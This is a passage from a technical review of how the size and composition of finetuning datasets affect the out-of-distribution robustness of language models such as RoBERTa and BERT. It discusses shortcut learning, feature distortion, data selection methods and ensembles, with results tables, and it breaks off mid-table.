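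The removal experiments lower both the number of counterexamples and their share of the data, while cutting a dataset at random usually lowers only their number. If the share matters more than the number, random cuts would do less harm than these experiments suggest.

Other data can also make the same counterexamples more useful. Training on the three related datasets raised BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 36.1% to 45.9%, but most of this gain disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed QQP's own counterexamples.

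### More examples can teach the shortcut

A pretrained model may already do fairly well on cases where a shortcut fails, and finetuning can remove that ability. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* by finetuning RoBERTa-large on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples of the data at each size. They used a fill-in-the-blank prompt, which let them test the model before finetuning as well.

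They finetuned on MultiNLI, QQP and SNLI, and paired each with a test set of sentence pairs that share many words. For SNLI this was the Scramble Test, where the model has to classify "The woman is more cheerful than the man" as contradicting "The man is more cheerful than the woman". As the finetuning sets grew, ID scores rose quickly and OOD scores fell. The table gives median results for 512 examples per label. The QQP and PAWS scores are F1, and the others are accuracies.

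| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS | SNLI (ID) | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not finetuned | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Finetuned with a prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Same, weights kept near pretrained values | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Same, first 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
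| Finetuned with a new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

As in McCoy and colleagues' tests, the HANS average hides a bias towards predicting entailment. On pairs with reordered words, median accuracy rose to 100% when the right answer was entailment and fell below 10% when it wasn't. RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT also lost 5 to 8 points on HANS, ending at about 50%.

The make-up of MultiNLI helps explain this. A finetuning set with 512 examples per label has 1,536 pairs. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, about eight of those should support the word-overlap shortcut and one should contradict it. But these fully overlapping pairs can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs had already dropped with 32 examples per label, and a set of 96 pairs is more likely than not to contain no fully overlapping pair. The model must also be learning from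 pairs that overlap only partly.

To limit the damage, Utama and colleagues added a penalty for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary finetuning loss, $\theta_i$ is a parameter's current value and $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ rises during training, so the penalty has the most weight at the start. The penalty recovered about two-thirds of the drop in performance on HANS and about a third on PAWS and the Scramble Test, and lowered ID scores by less than two points. Freezing the first 18 layers worked slightly better on HANS, but it lowered MultiNLI accuracy by almost eight points and made the Scramble Test result worse.

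Larger datasets also mean more updates, so Utama and colleagues varied the number of passes while keeping the number of examples fixed. They used 10 to 50 passes over 32 examples per label, and one to nine passes over 512. In both cases, accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS dropped immediately and then stayed about the same. They conclude that the number of examples probably matters more than the number of updates. This is better evidence than most studies offer, though it can't rule out an effect of the earliest updates.

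Tu and colleagues' results look quite different. When they finetuned BERT-base on all of MultiNLI, its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass, while its MultiNLI accuracy levelled off at around the third. The results could differ because the full dataset has hundreds of counterexamples for the model to learn from on later passes, while a set of 1,536 pairs has one to three.

### Finetuning can distort the pretrained features

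*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) argues that starting with a random output layer can damage even very good pretrained features. The new layer predicts poorly at first, and the large errors cause training to change the layers below it too.

They show this with a model that has only two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ turns the input into features and $v$ is the output layer. If the correct answer for a training input $x$ is $y$, the error is $r = y - v^\top Bx$. One update on the squared error with learning rate $\eta$ changes $B$ by

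$$\Delta B = 2\eta\, r\, v\, x^\top$$

and changes the features of some other input $u$ by

$$\Delta B\,u = 2\eta\, r\, v\,(x^\top u)$$

If $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$ and finetuning never changes the features of $u$. But the output layer adjusts to the new features of the training inputs, so it no longer suits the old features of $u$.

As a small example, suppose each input has two numbers, the correct answer is their sum, and the pretrained layer computes that sum, so $B = (1, 1)$ and the best output weight is $v = 1$. The only training input is (1, 0), with answer 1.

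- If we train only the output layer, it learns $v = 1$. The model then gives the correct answer, 1, for the OOD input (0, 1).
- If we train both layers, starting from $v = 0$, the first weight in $B$ grows along with $v$ while the second stays at 1. With very small updates, the first weight squared minus $v^2$ stays at 1, and training stops when their product is 1. The first weight is then about 1.27 and $v$ is about 0.79. The model still answers 1 for the training input, but 0.79 for (0, 1).

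Stopping early doesn't help, because $v$ rises steadily to 0.79 and never gets close to 1. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that when the pretrained features are good and the OOD inputs go beyond the directions in the training data, finetuning has some OOD error at every point in training.

What this predicts for the amount of data is less clear. In the invented example, a thousand more training inputs on the first axis would change nothing, but adding (0, 1) with its correct answer would remove the distortion completely. A larger random sample usually covers more directions, so cutting the data should do harm. But a larger sample can also change the features more. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, approximate the change in an input's features after one pass over $N$ examples as

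$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i$$

where $\Theta$ measures how much training on $x_i$ affects the features of $x$, $V_0$ is the output layer at the start, and $\delta_i$ is the initial error on example $i$. The sum has one term per example, so more examples can add up to a larger change, although some terms may cancel.

The formula also suggests a remedy. If we first train only the output layer and then finetune the whole model, the errors $\delta_i$ are already smaller when the features start to change. Kumar and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, with ten OOD test sets:

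| Training method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model from the start | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then whole model | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On the two test sets most like the training data, ordinary finetuning did better than training only the output layer, which agrees with the theory. Choosing the stopping point by OOD accuracy raised ordinary finetuning's average OOD accuracy to only 61.3%.

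The measured changes in the features fit the theory less closely. The theory predicts that finetuning changes the features of ID images more than those of OOD images. On one dataset of animal photos, the average change was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The difference is small, probably because real OOD images still have a lot in common with the training images. Training the output layer first reduced both changes to about 0.001.

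Kumar and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data within a dataset, but their training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million, so the problem isn't limited to small sets. On DomainNet, ordinary finetuning did 24 points worse than training only the output layer, the largest deficit on any of their datasets. DomainNet also had one of the smallest training sets, but it differs from the others in too many ways for this to be strong evidence about the effect of quantity.

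On language tasks, training the output layer first also seems to help, though perhaps by less. *GLUE-X* reports a slight improvement in OOD performance. Tomihari and Sato report that with RoBERTa-base it improves results on both ID and OOD data and changes the model's features less. When they finetuned with LoRA on RTE, it reduced the average change in features from 10.6 to 4.6. They also found that this first stage makes the output weights much larger, so small changes in the features are enough to change the answer. The larger weights can make the model overconfident, but rescaling its outputs after training largely fixes this.

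Feature distortion could explain why, in Awadalla and colleagues' question-answering experiments, models finetuned with a prompt had higher effective robustness than models with a new output layer. But a new layer can't be the main cause of the losses Utama and colleagues saw, because RoBERTa-large's score on HANS fell by almost 8 points even without one, compared with 10 points with one.

### Pretraining doesn't correct a biased finetuning set

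The finetuning data matters partly because pretraining doesn't make models robust to every kind of shift. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2025), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps models extrapolate to new kinds of input but doesn't stop them from learning biases in the finetuning data. Suppose a model is finetuned to tell cats from dogs using photos in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Pretraining may help it recognise them at night, even if all the finetuning photos were taken by day. It won't help much if the test photos show mostly outdoor cats and indoor dogs, because the model learned from the finetuning photos to use the setting to tell them apart.

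Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. Starting from pretrained weights $w_{\text{init}}$, finetuning ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

Here $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the finetuning data, and the last term is the part of the pretrained weights in directions the data doesn't cover. Finetuning replaces what the model had learned about the covered directions and keeps the rest. (Kumar and colleagues' model also leaves uncovered directions alone, but its shared output layer changes, and this is what causes the errors there.)

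A larger finetuning set usually covers more directions, so less of the model's behavior depends on pretraining alone. This should improve robustness if the extra data is representative and reduce it if the data has a bias that the pretrained model didn't have.

The experiments used image classifiers and measured effective robustness relative to models trained from scratch. In one, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted the training images in colours that often matched the class, then tested on images with random tints. The pretrained models had almost no effective robustness. They had much more on upside-down images, which they had not seen in finetuning. Training the output layer first, which is meant to reduce feature distortion, didn't help with the misleading tint, so reducing distortion doesn't seem to remove a bias in the data.

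Tu and colleagues found that pretraining helps on HANS, even though the problem there is a shortcut in the finetuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that such datasets contain so few counterexamples to the shortcut that the test cases are almost new to the model, and pretraining helps it generalise from those few. In their own experiment, pretrained models had higher effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the misleading tint than when fewer did.

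They also show that a model may need very little finetuning data once the bias is removed. In CelebA, a collection of photos of celebrities, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A classifier that learns hair colour from these photos can therefore use gender as a shortcut, which fails on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photos of women, made a copy of each with the hair colour changed, and finetuned CLIP on the 64 images. The resulting model was more robust than CLIP finetuned on all of CelebA, and still accurate overall. It also worked on men, although the finetuning set had none.

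A random set of 64 CelebA images probably wouldn't have worked as well. Even if all of them showed men, we would expect only about one to be blond. The experiment changed both the number of images and their bias, so it is evidence for choosing examples carefully, not for using fewer.

### When does more data help, and when does it hurt?

Cutting the finetuning set should reduce robustness under the counterexample explanation and improve it under the shortcut-learning explanation. Both explanations can hold for the same dataset at different sizes, because the examples that support a shortcut usually far outnumber the counterexamples to it.

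Suppose a model needs to see five pairs of a given kind before it learns from them. At the rates McCoy and colleagues counted in MultiNLI, a random sample of about 900 examples should contain five fully overlapping pairs that support the shortcut, and a sample of about 7,500 should contain five that contradict it. With fewer than 900 examples, the model would mostly keep its pretrained behaviour. Between 900 and 7,500, more data would make it rely on the shortcut more. Beyond 7,500, more data would start to teach it the exceptions. The number five is invented, and accuracy must start to decline before 900 examples, since 96 pairs were enough to lower it in Utama and colleagues' experiments.

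Results for RoBERTa-large fit this pattern. It got 62.6% on HANS without finetuning. With a new output layer, it got 52.6% after finetuning on 1,536 MultiNLI pairs and 77.1% after finetuning on the full dataset. But the last score comes from Tu and colleagues and the other two from Utama and colleagues, and the two groups trained their models differently. Some other results don't fit the pattern. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa-large with adapters got 67.8% on HANS after training on 1,024 random pairs. The larger OPT models that Mosbach and colleagues tested improved on HANS as the number of examples rose towards 128. The decline at intermediate amounts of data may therefore be smaller, or absent, with other models and finetuning methods.

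If this account is right, more data is most likely to hurt robustness when the pretrained model already handles the difficult cases and the added data contains few counterexamples. It is most likely to help when the pretrained model does badly on those cases or the added data contains many counterexamples. For shifts that don't involve a shortcut, such as the longer problems in Atom-Task, more examples may help the model learn the task better.

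| Explanation | Expected effect of a random cut in data | Tested by varying the amount of data? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing counterexamples | Harm | Partly: Tu and colleagues varied the number of counterexamples but kept most of the other data |
| Learning the shortcut | Benefit | Yes: Utama and colleagues used 16 to 512 examples per label |
| Feature distortion | Unclear | No: the link to quantity is inferred from the theory |
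| Bias that pretraining can't correct | Depends on the bias | Only indirectly: the 64-image set was also less biased |

GPT-4o-mini's early loss on the hard NLI sets could also fit the shortcut-learning explanation. But those test sets don't target a single shortcut, so nobody can count the counterexamples in the model's finetuning data.

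## Does it matter which examples are kept?

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In four experiments with RoBERTa-large, a well-chosen third of the finetuning data gave higher OOD accuracy than the full set, while a random third gave lower accuracy. But small subsets that contain only difficult examples often do much worse than random ones, and some models learn nothing useful from them.

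Comparing random and chosen subsets of the same size helps separate the effect of having fewer examples from the effect of covering fewer cases. The results below are for plain OOD accuracy unless noted.

### Sorting examples by how a model learns them

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sorted examples by how a model's predictions changed during finetuning. After each of $E$ passes through the data, they recorded the probability $p_e$ that the model gave to the correct label $y_i^*$ of example $x_i$. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

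$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y_i^* \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\right)^2}$$

Plotting one against the other gives a map of the dataset with three regions:

- Easy examples have high confidence and low variability. They make up most of the data.
- Ambiguous examples have high variability. With invented numbers, probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 over five passes give a confidence of 0.54 and a variability of 0.26.
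- Hard examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model keeps getting them wrong. Many have incorrect labels. In one SNLI pair, pedestrians walk down a street past a pub, the hypothesis is that they are outside, and the label is "contradiction".

Swayamdipta and colleagues then finetuned new copies of RoBERTa-large on a third of each dataset. The OOD test for WinoGrande was a set of original Winograd schemas. For SNLI and MultiNLI, it was NLI Diagnostics, which has 1,105 handcrafted pairs. In the fourth dataset, QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the OOD test adds distracting sentences.

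| Finetuning data | WinoGrande ID | WinoGrande OOD | SNLI ID | SNLI OOD | MultiNLI ID | MultiNLI OOD | QNLI ID | QNLI OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Hardest third | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

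Swayamdipta and colleagues found that keeping a random third of the data lowered OOD accuracy by 0.4 to 3.4 points compared with the full dataset. Keeping the most ambiguous third gave OOD accuracy 2.0 to 5.6 points higher than the random third, and higher than the full dataset every time. ID accuracy with the ambiguous third stayed within about a point of the full-data figure, so effective robustness probably rose too, though they didn't fit a baseline.

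The QNLI gain is the most convincing of these because it is an average over three runs on 5,324 OOD items. The WinoGrande OOD test has only 424 items, so the lead of 1.6 points over the full data is about seven items. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs, not averages.

Easy examples were the worst choice. Finetuning on the third of WinoGrande with the highest confidence gave 69.4% accuracy ID and 83.9% OOD, both lower than finetuning on a random third.

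This kind of selection doesn't save labelling, because it needs a label for every example and a finetuning run on the whole dataset. *FTFT* (2023) reports that a different model, even a smaller one, can select the examples, which saves computation but not labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues also tried choosing examples before labelling them. They trained a model on a random 1% of WinoGrande and used its uncertainty to choose a third of the data. Finetuning on that third gave 85.7% OOD, practically the same as finetuning on a random third. But 1% of WinoGrande is about 400 examples, too few for RoBERTa-large to learn the task, so the model's uncertainty was probably a poor guide to which examples to choose.

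### When the chosen subset gets too small

Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained models on different shares of WinoGrande, from the most ambiguous 50% down to the most ambiguous 1%. Subsets of 25% or more worked well. A model trained on the most ambiguous 17%, still almost 7,000 examples, did no better than guessing, even after several restarts. With random subsets, this happened only at 1%.

Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples was enough to fix the training. The model then did better than one finetuned on a random subset when tested on ID data, but no better when tested on OOD data. A model seems to need some easy examples to learn the task, but adding them at this subset size removed the OOD advantage.

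Tayaranian, Mozafari and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pruning of Fine-Tuning Datasets for Transformer-Based Language Models*, found the same weakness on other tasks, though they measured only ID accuracy. They finetuned each model six times and, for each example, counted the runs in which the model classified it correctly after every pass. With OPT-350M on MultiNLI, finetuning on examples with a count of 1 to 4 gave 81% accuracy. Adding the examples with a count of 5 raised this to 83%, but adding those with a count of 0 lowered it to 43%. Adding examples that the model never learns reliably can therefore make a finetuning set much worse.

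Subsets of the most ambiguous examples contained many of these, and accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly as the subsets got smaller. Random subsets had no such drops. Their accuracy stayed close to that of the best subsets Tayaranian and colleagues could build, and was usually a little lower.

### Why did filtering hurt in another comparison?

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Generalized but not Robust?* that more data improves OOD accuracy and that filtering hurts it. Their filter, AFLite, comes from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). It trains simple classifiers on small parts of the data and removes the examples they classify easily, since a shortcut may be enough to solve these.

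The comparison covered three tasks: NLI with RoBERTa finetuned on SNLI, question answering with BERT finetuned on Natural Questions, and handwritten digit recognition. The OOD figures are averages over several test sets.

| Finetuning data | NLI ID | NLI OOD | Questions ID | Questions OOD | Digits ID | Digits OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 89.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 98.4 | 46.0 |
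| With other datasets added | 87.8 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 98.5 | 47.4 |
| With altered copies added | 87.2 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 99.3 | 53.2 |
| Filtered to a tenth | 62.6 | 65.8 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 95.3 | 33.7 |

The results for NLI don't fit the general conclusion, because the model finetuned on the filtered tenth of the data had the highest OOD average. Nearly all of that gain came from HANS, whose three scores rose by 5.7, 18.1 and 16.8 points, while the average over the other seven OOD scores barely changed. Filtering also lowered ID accuracy by 27 points, so few people would want to deploy the model, even though its effective robustness is very high.

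The size of the subset explains part of the disagreement with *Dataset Cartography*. Gokhale and colleagues kept a tenth of the data, and at that size the ambiguous examples from WinoGrande didn't work either. AFLite can work when it leaves enough data. When Swayamdipta and colleagues used it to keep a third of WinoGrande, OOD accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for the full data. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* also used about a third of SNLI (182,000 examples) for its OOD tests, and the filtered set did better than a random set of that size.

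The baselines differ too. On the two language tasks, Gokhale and colleagues compared the filtered tenth only with the full dataset, so we can't tell how much of the 11.5-point loss in question answering came from the filter rather than from having 90% less data. On the digit task, they also tested random subsets of equal size. These had higher OOD accuracy than the filtered subsets, so the filter itself reduced accuracy on that task.

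The question-answering filter was also a new version of AFLite, a method designed for classification. Gokhale and colleagues trained models to guess the answer from the passage without seeing the question, then kept the examples on which the guesses were worst. This removes questions a model can answer by a shortcut, but it could leave a high share of odd or badly labelled ones.

Whether more data helps also depends on which examples are added. Gokhale and colleagues found that adding five other question-answering datasets raised OOD accuracy by 9.8 points, while adding an altered copy of every question doubled the number of examples but lowered OOD accuracy by 0.6 points. They didn't add the same number of examples in both cases, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the other datasets helped because they covered new kinds of text and questions.

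### Do difficult examples weaken shortcuts?

If easy examples are the ones that a shortcut solves, then keeping the difficult ones should weaken the shortcut. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten datasets. (A coreset is a small subset chosen to train a model about as well as the full data.) Eight of the datasets contain images. The two text datasets, on which they finetuned BERT, are:

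- CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments. Mentions of groups such as women, Muslims or Black people are more common in the toxic comments, so a model can use them as a shortcut.
- MultiNLI, where words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions.

They measured the strength of a shortcut by a bias level:

$$\text{bias level} = \max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

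where $y$ is a label and $a$ is the presence or absence of the shortcut feature. MultiNLI's bias level is 2.28, meaning that negation words are 2.28 times as common in contradictions as in the dataset as a whole.

To choose subsets, Dharmasiri and colleagues used five scores. Three come from a model finetuned on the full dataset:

- EL2N is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer.
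- Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities.
- Forgetting is how often the model learns an example and then gets it wrong again.

The other two use a pretrained model's features. SelfSup measures an example's distance from the nearest cluster of similar examples, and SupProto measures its distance from the centre of its class.

For each score, the researchers kept the highest-scoring (difficult) examples, the lowest-scoring (easy) ones, those near the median, or a sample from every level. They balanced the labels as far as possible and used the same number of updates at every size, so training length can't explain the results. They then grouped the test data by label and shortcut feature and reported the accuracy of the worst group, without correcting for average accuracy.

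Selecting difficult examples by EL2N lowered the bias level, and selecting easy ones raised it. On several datasets, the two feature-based scores carried little information about the shortcut. On CivilComments, for instance, SupProto was no better than a random ordering at finding examples that go against the shortcut.

However, a lower bias level didn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy. When 40% of the data was kept, difficult examples did better than random ones on most of the image datasets but worse on both text datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracies for text, with difficulty measured by EL2N. "Balanced" subsets contain randomly chosen examples from each group, in numbers as equal as possible, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

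| Share kept | MultiNLI, random | MultiNLI, difficult | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, balanced | CivilComments, random | CivilComments, difficult | CivilComments, easy | CivilComments, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.0 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 70.8 |
| 40% | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 7.7 | 45.6 | 63.2 | 77.9 | 5.0 | 34.8 | 72.2 |
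| 5% | 32.5 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 62.3 | 66.6 | 7.2 | 29.6 | 75.0 |

Accuracy varies irregularly with subset size, so small differences mean little. But the collapse in accuracy from finetuning on the difficult subsets is far too large to be noise. With 10% of the data, average accuracy was 19.5% on MultiNLI, where guessing among three labels gives 33%, and 10.0% on CivilComments, where guessing between two gives 50%.

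Accuracy this far below chance suggests that the models learned the task backwards. EL2N is highest when a model confidently predicts a different label from the one in the dataset. A subset of such cases would contain many wrong labels and misleading examples, such as friendly-looking comments labelled toxic, and a model finetuned on it would learn to predict labels that follow the same pattern. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that removing the 3% of examples with the highest scores improved worst-group accuracy in several cases where the difficult subsets had failed.

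### More variety with the same number of examples

In the experiments above, the researchers chose examples from an existing dataset. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) instead changed the examples. They finetuned two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training data for this task had 3,981 positions, each with the correct next move, and the prompt always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right".

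One kind of OOD test renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and explained the new names in the prompt. The other used larger grids, two boxes or both. After ordinary finetuning, Qwen solved 98% of the familiar puzzles and none with renamed moves. But when Lin and colleagues gave it a prompt with the new names and scored its answers by the old ones, it solved 93%. The names had never varied in finetuning, so the model had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that explained them.

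They then replaced the names of the moves in every finetuning example with four random words, and defined each word in the prompt. This added variety without adding any positions. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives average success rates over the three tests of each kind.

| Finetuning data | Qwen, ID | Qwen, renamed moves | Qwen, harder puzzles | Llama, ID | Llama, renamed moves | Llama, harder puzzles |
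|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 39% | 92% | 0% | 30% |
| Varied names | 91% | 88% | 32% | 91% | 88% | 26% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% | 99% | 32% | 47% |
| Both | 100% | 98% | 57% | 99% | 96% | 52% |

Varying the names almost solved the renaming problem but made the models slightly worse at harder puzzles, so the benefit was specific to what varied. Results were similar on the second task, an arithmetic card game. Varying the values of the face cards raised Qwen's success rate from 23% to 71% when those cards had a new, small value, but only from 2% to 3% when the cards included numbers larger than any in finetuning. With worked reasoning, Qwen reached 80% on the larger numbers.

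The gains from worked reasoning are harder to separate from quantity. Lin and colleagues first trained another model on the same task by reinforcement learning. They then used it to generate 16 solutions to each problem and kept all the correct ones. The finetuning set could therefore contain several solutions to one problem, and each was much longer than a bare answer. They also chose checkpoints by average performance on tests that included the OOD ones, so the success rates are somewhat optimistic. Their experiments can't show how many ordinary examples would match the gain from variety, because none of them varied the number of examples.

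### How much of the effect of quantity is coverage?

In the MultiNLI data used by Dharmasiri and colleagues, the rarest group for one shortcut has 1,521 pairs, or 0.74% of the data. A random 5% of the dataset should contain roughly 76 of these pairs, while a balanced 5% could include all of them. Shrinking a balanced subset therefore removes common cases while keeping the rare ones.

Finetuning on 5% of the data instead of 60% lowered worst-group accuracy by 25.5 points with random subsets, but by only 3.2 points with balanced ones. By this measure, poorer coverage caused nearly nine-tenths of the worst group's drop with random subsets. Balancing did not reduce the drop in average accuracy, which was about 11 points with either kind of subset.

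This estimate probably overstates the role of coverage, because the balanced subsets may also benefit from the rare groups' growing share as the subsets get smaller. It also depends heavily on one result, the random 5% subset, and on CivilComments random cuts did little harm until only 5% of the data was left. Still, the estimate agrees with Tu and colleagues' results from removing counterexamples and with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results from a small de-biased photo set. On tests that target a known shortcut, most of the apparent effect of quantity probably comes from coverage.

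There is less reason to think so for other shifts. On longer Atom-Task problems, a smaller random set has both fewer examples and fewer combinations of operations, and nobody has separated the two effects. Stacey and colleagues' better-chosen examples recovered only a small part of the performance GPT-4o-mini lost on hard NLI sets. General diversity isn't a safe substitute for covering the right cases, since Bhargava and colleagues' diverse subset did worse on HANS than their random one.

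Balancing the groups also requires knowing the shortcut and labelling every example for it. Without that knowledge, random sampling is safer for a small set, and the simplest way to get more rare cases is to collect more examples.

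## Does an ensemble of finetuned models recover the lost accuracy?

Combining several finetuned models usually raises ID accuracy a little, and it can help more on OOD data if the models make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same shortcut, combining them doesn't help and can lower accuracy.

The studies below offer only indirect evidence on whether an ensemble can make up for a smaller finetuning set. None of them finetuned several language models on reduced data, combined them, and compared the ensemble's OOD accuracy with that of one model finetuned on all the data. Their results are for plain accuracy unless noted.

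### Voting and averaging

The models in an ensemble are its members. In a vote, each member picks a label and the most common label wins. The alternative is to average the probabilities that the $M$ members give to each label $y$ for an input $x$, and pick the label with the highest average:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

Averaging the members' probabilities gives more weight to confident members than a majority vote does. Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 to the correct label on a task with two labels. The vote is wrong by two to one, but the average is 0.6, so averaging gets the right answer. Averaging can also overturn a correct vote, as it does with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, which average 0.4.

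Combining identical models changes nothing, so the members have to differ. A developer can vary:

- the starting weights of whatever finetuning adds to the model, such as a new output layer or a LoRA adapter (small added matrices that are the only part finetuning changes)
- the order of the finetuning examples
- the subset of examples that each member sees
- hyperparameters such as the learning rate
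- the pretrained model

### When does a vote help?

Suppose three members vote on a task with two labels, and each is right with probability $a$. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$$

If they all make the same errors, the vote is right exactly as often as each member.

| Accuracy of each member | Vote, identical errors | Vote, independent errors |
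|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 66% | 66% | 73.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% |

Voting helps when the ensemble's members are right more than half the time. When their accuracy is below 50%, the majority is usually wrong, so the ensemble does worse than its members.

Real errors are rarely independent, but there is an exact rule for three members and two labels that doesn't assume independence. The vote's accuracy minus the members' average accuracy is

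$$\frac{s_2 - s_1}{3}$$

where $s_2$ is the share of inputs on which exactly two members are right and $s_1$ is the share on which exactly one is. On the first kind of input, the members average two-thirds and the vote scores 1. On the second kind, they average one-third and the vote scores 0. Disagreement is therefore necessary for a gain, but it can just as easily cause a loss.

An average accuracy above 50% doesn't guarantee a gain from voting either. Suppose three models each get 90% on ordinary inputs and 30% on inputs where a shortcut they all use fails. On a test set with equal numbers of both, each model averages 60%. If their errors are independent within each group, a majority vote gets 97.2% on the ordinary inputs and 21.6% on the others, for an average of 59.4%.

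HANS is a test of this kind. Utama and colleagues' finetuned RoBERTa-large models correctly classified fewer than 10% of its non-entailment pairs with reordered words. A majority vote among three such models would classify less than 3% correctly if their errors were independent, and no more than 10% if they all made the same errors.

The same arithmetic applies if we split the finetuning data among the members. Suppose one model finetuned on all the data gets 70%, and three models finetuned on a third each get 66%. If their errors are independent, their majority vote gets 73.2%. The vote would still match the single model if each member got only 63.7%.

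But the vote's accuracy falls below 70% if the three members act as a single model on more than about 44% of inputs and independently on the rest. A vote among three members that were each finetuned on all the data could also reach up to 78.4%, so splitting the data is worthwhile only if it makes the members much more different from each other.

### How different are models finetuned from the same start?

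The members of an ensemble can make different mistakes on OOD data, even though they usually start from the same pretrained model and finetuning may change it only slightly. For example, BERT's results on HANS vary from seed to seed. An ensemble protects against picking an unlucky seed, but if most seeds produce a model that relies on word overlap, the ensemble will probably rely on it too.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares sources of diversity by measuring agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Earlier work on networks trained from scratch had found that agreement and accuracy often follow the same line. On the probit scale, written $\Phi^{-1}$, this means that

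$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}) + b \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{OOD}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{ID}) + b$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ in both equations. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so we can fit the second line on unlabelled OOD data and use it to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.

Estimating OOD accuracy from agreement between models works only if agreement falls on OOD data about as much as accuracy does. If the models all revert to the same pretrained behaviour, they will still agree as their accuracy falls, and the estimate will be too high. An estimate that is too high therefore suggests that the models make the same mistakes on OOD data.

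The experiments covered 450 finetuning runs of GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M and varied one source of diversity at a time. The distribution shifts included SQuAD to questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, and MultiNLI to SNLI. The table gives the average error in estimated OOD performance, as a percentage of the true value.

| What differed between members | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | SNLI |
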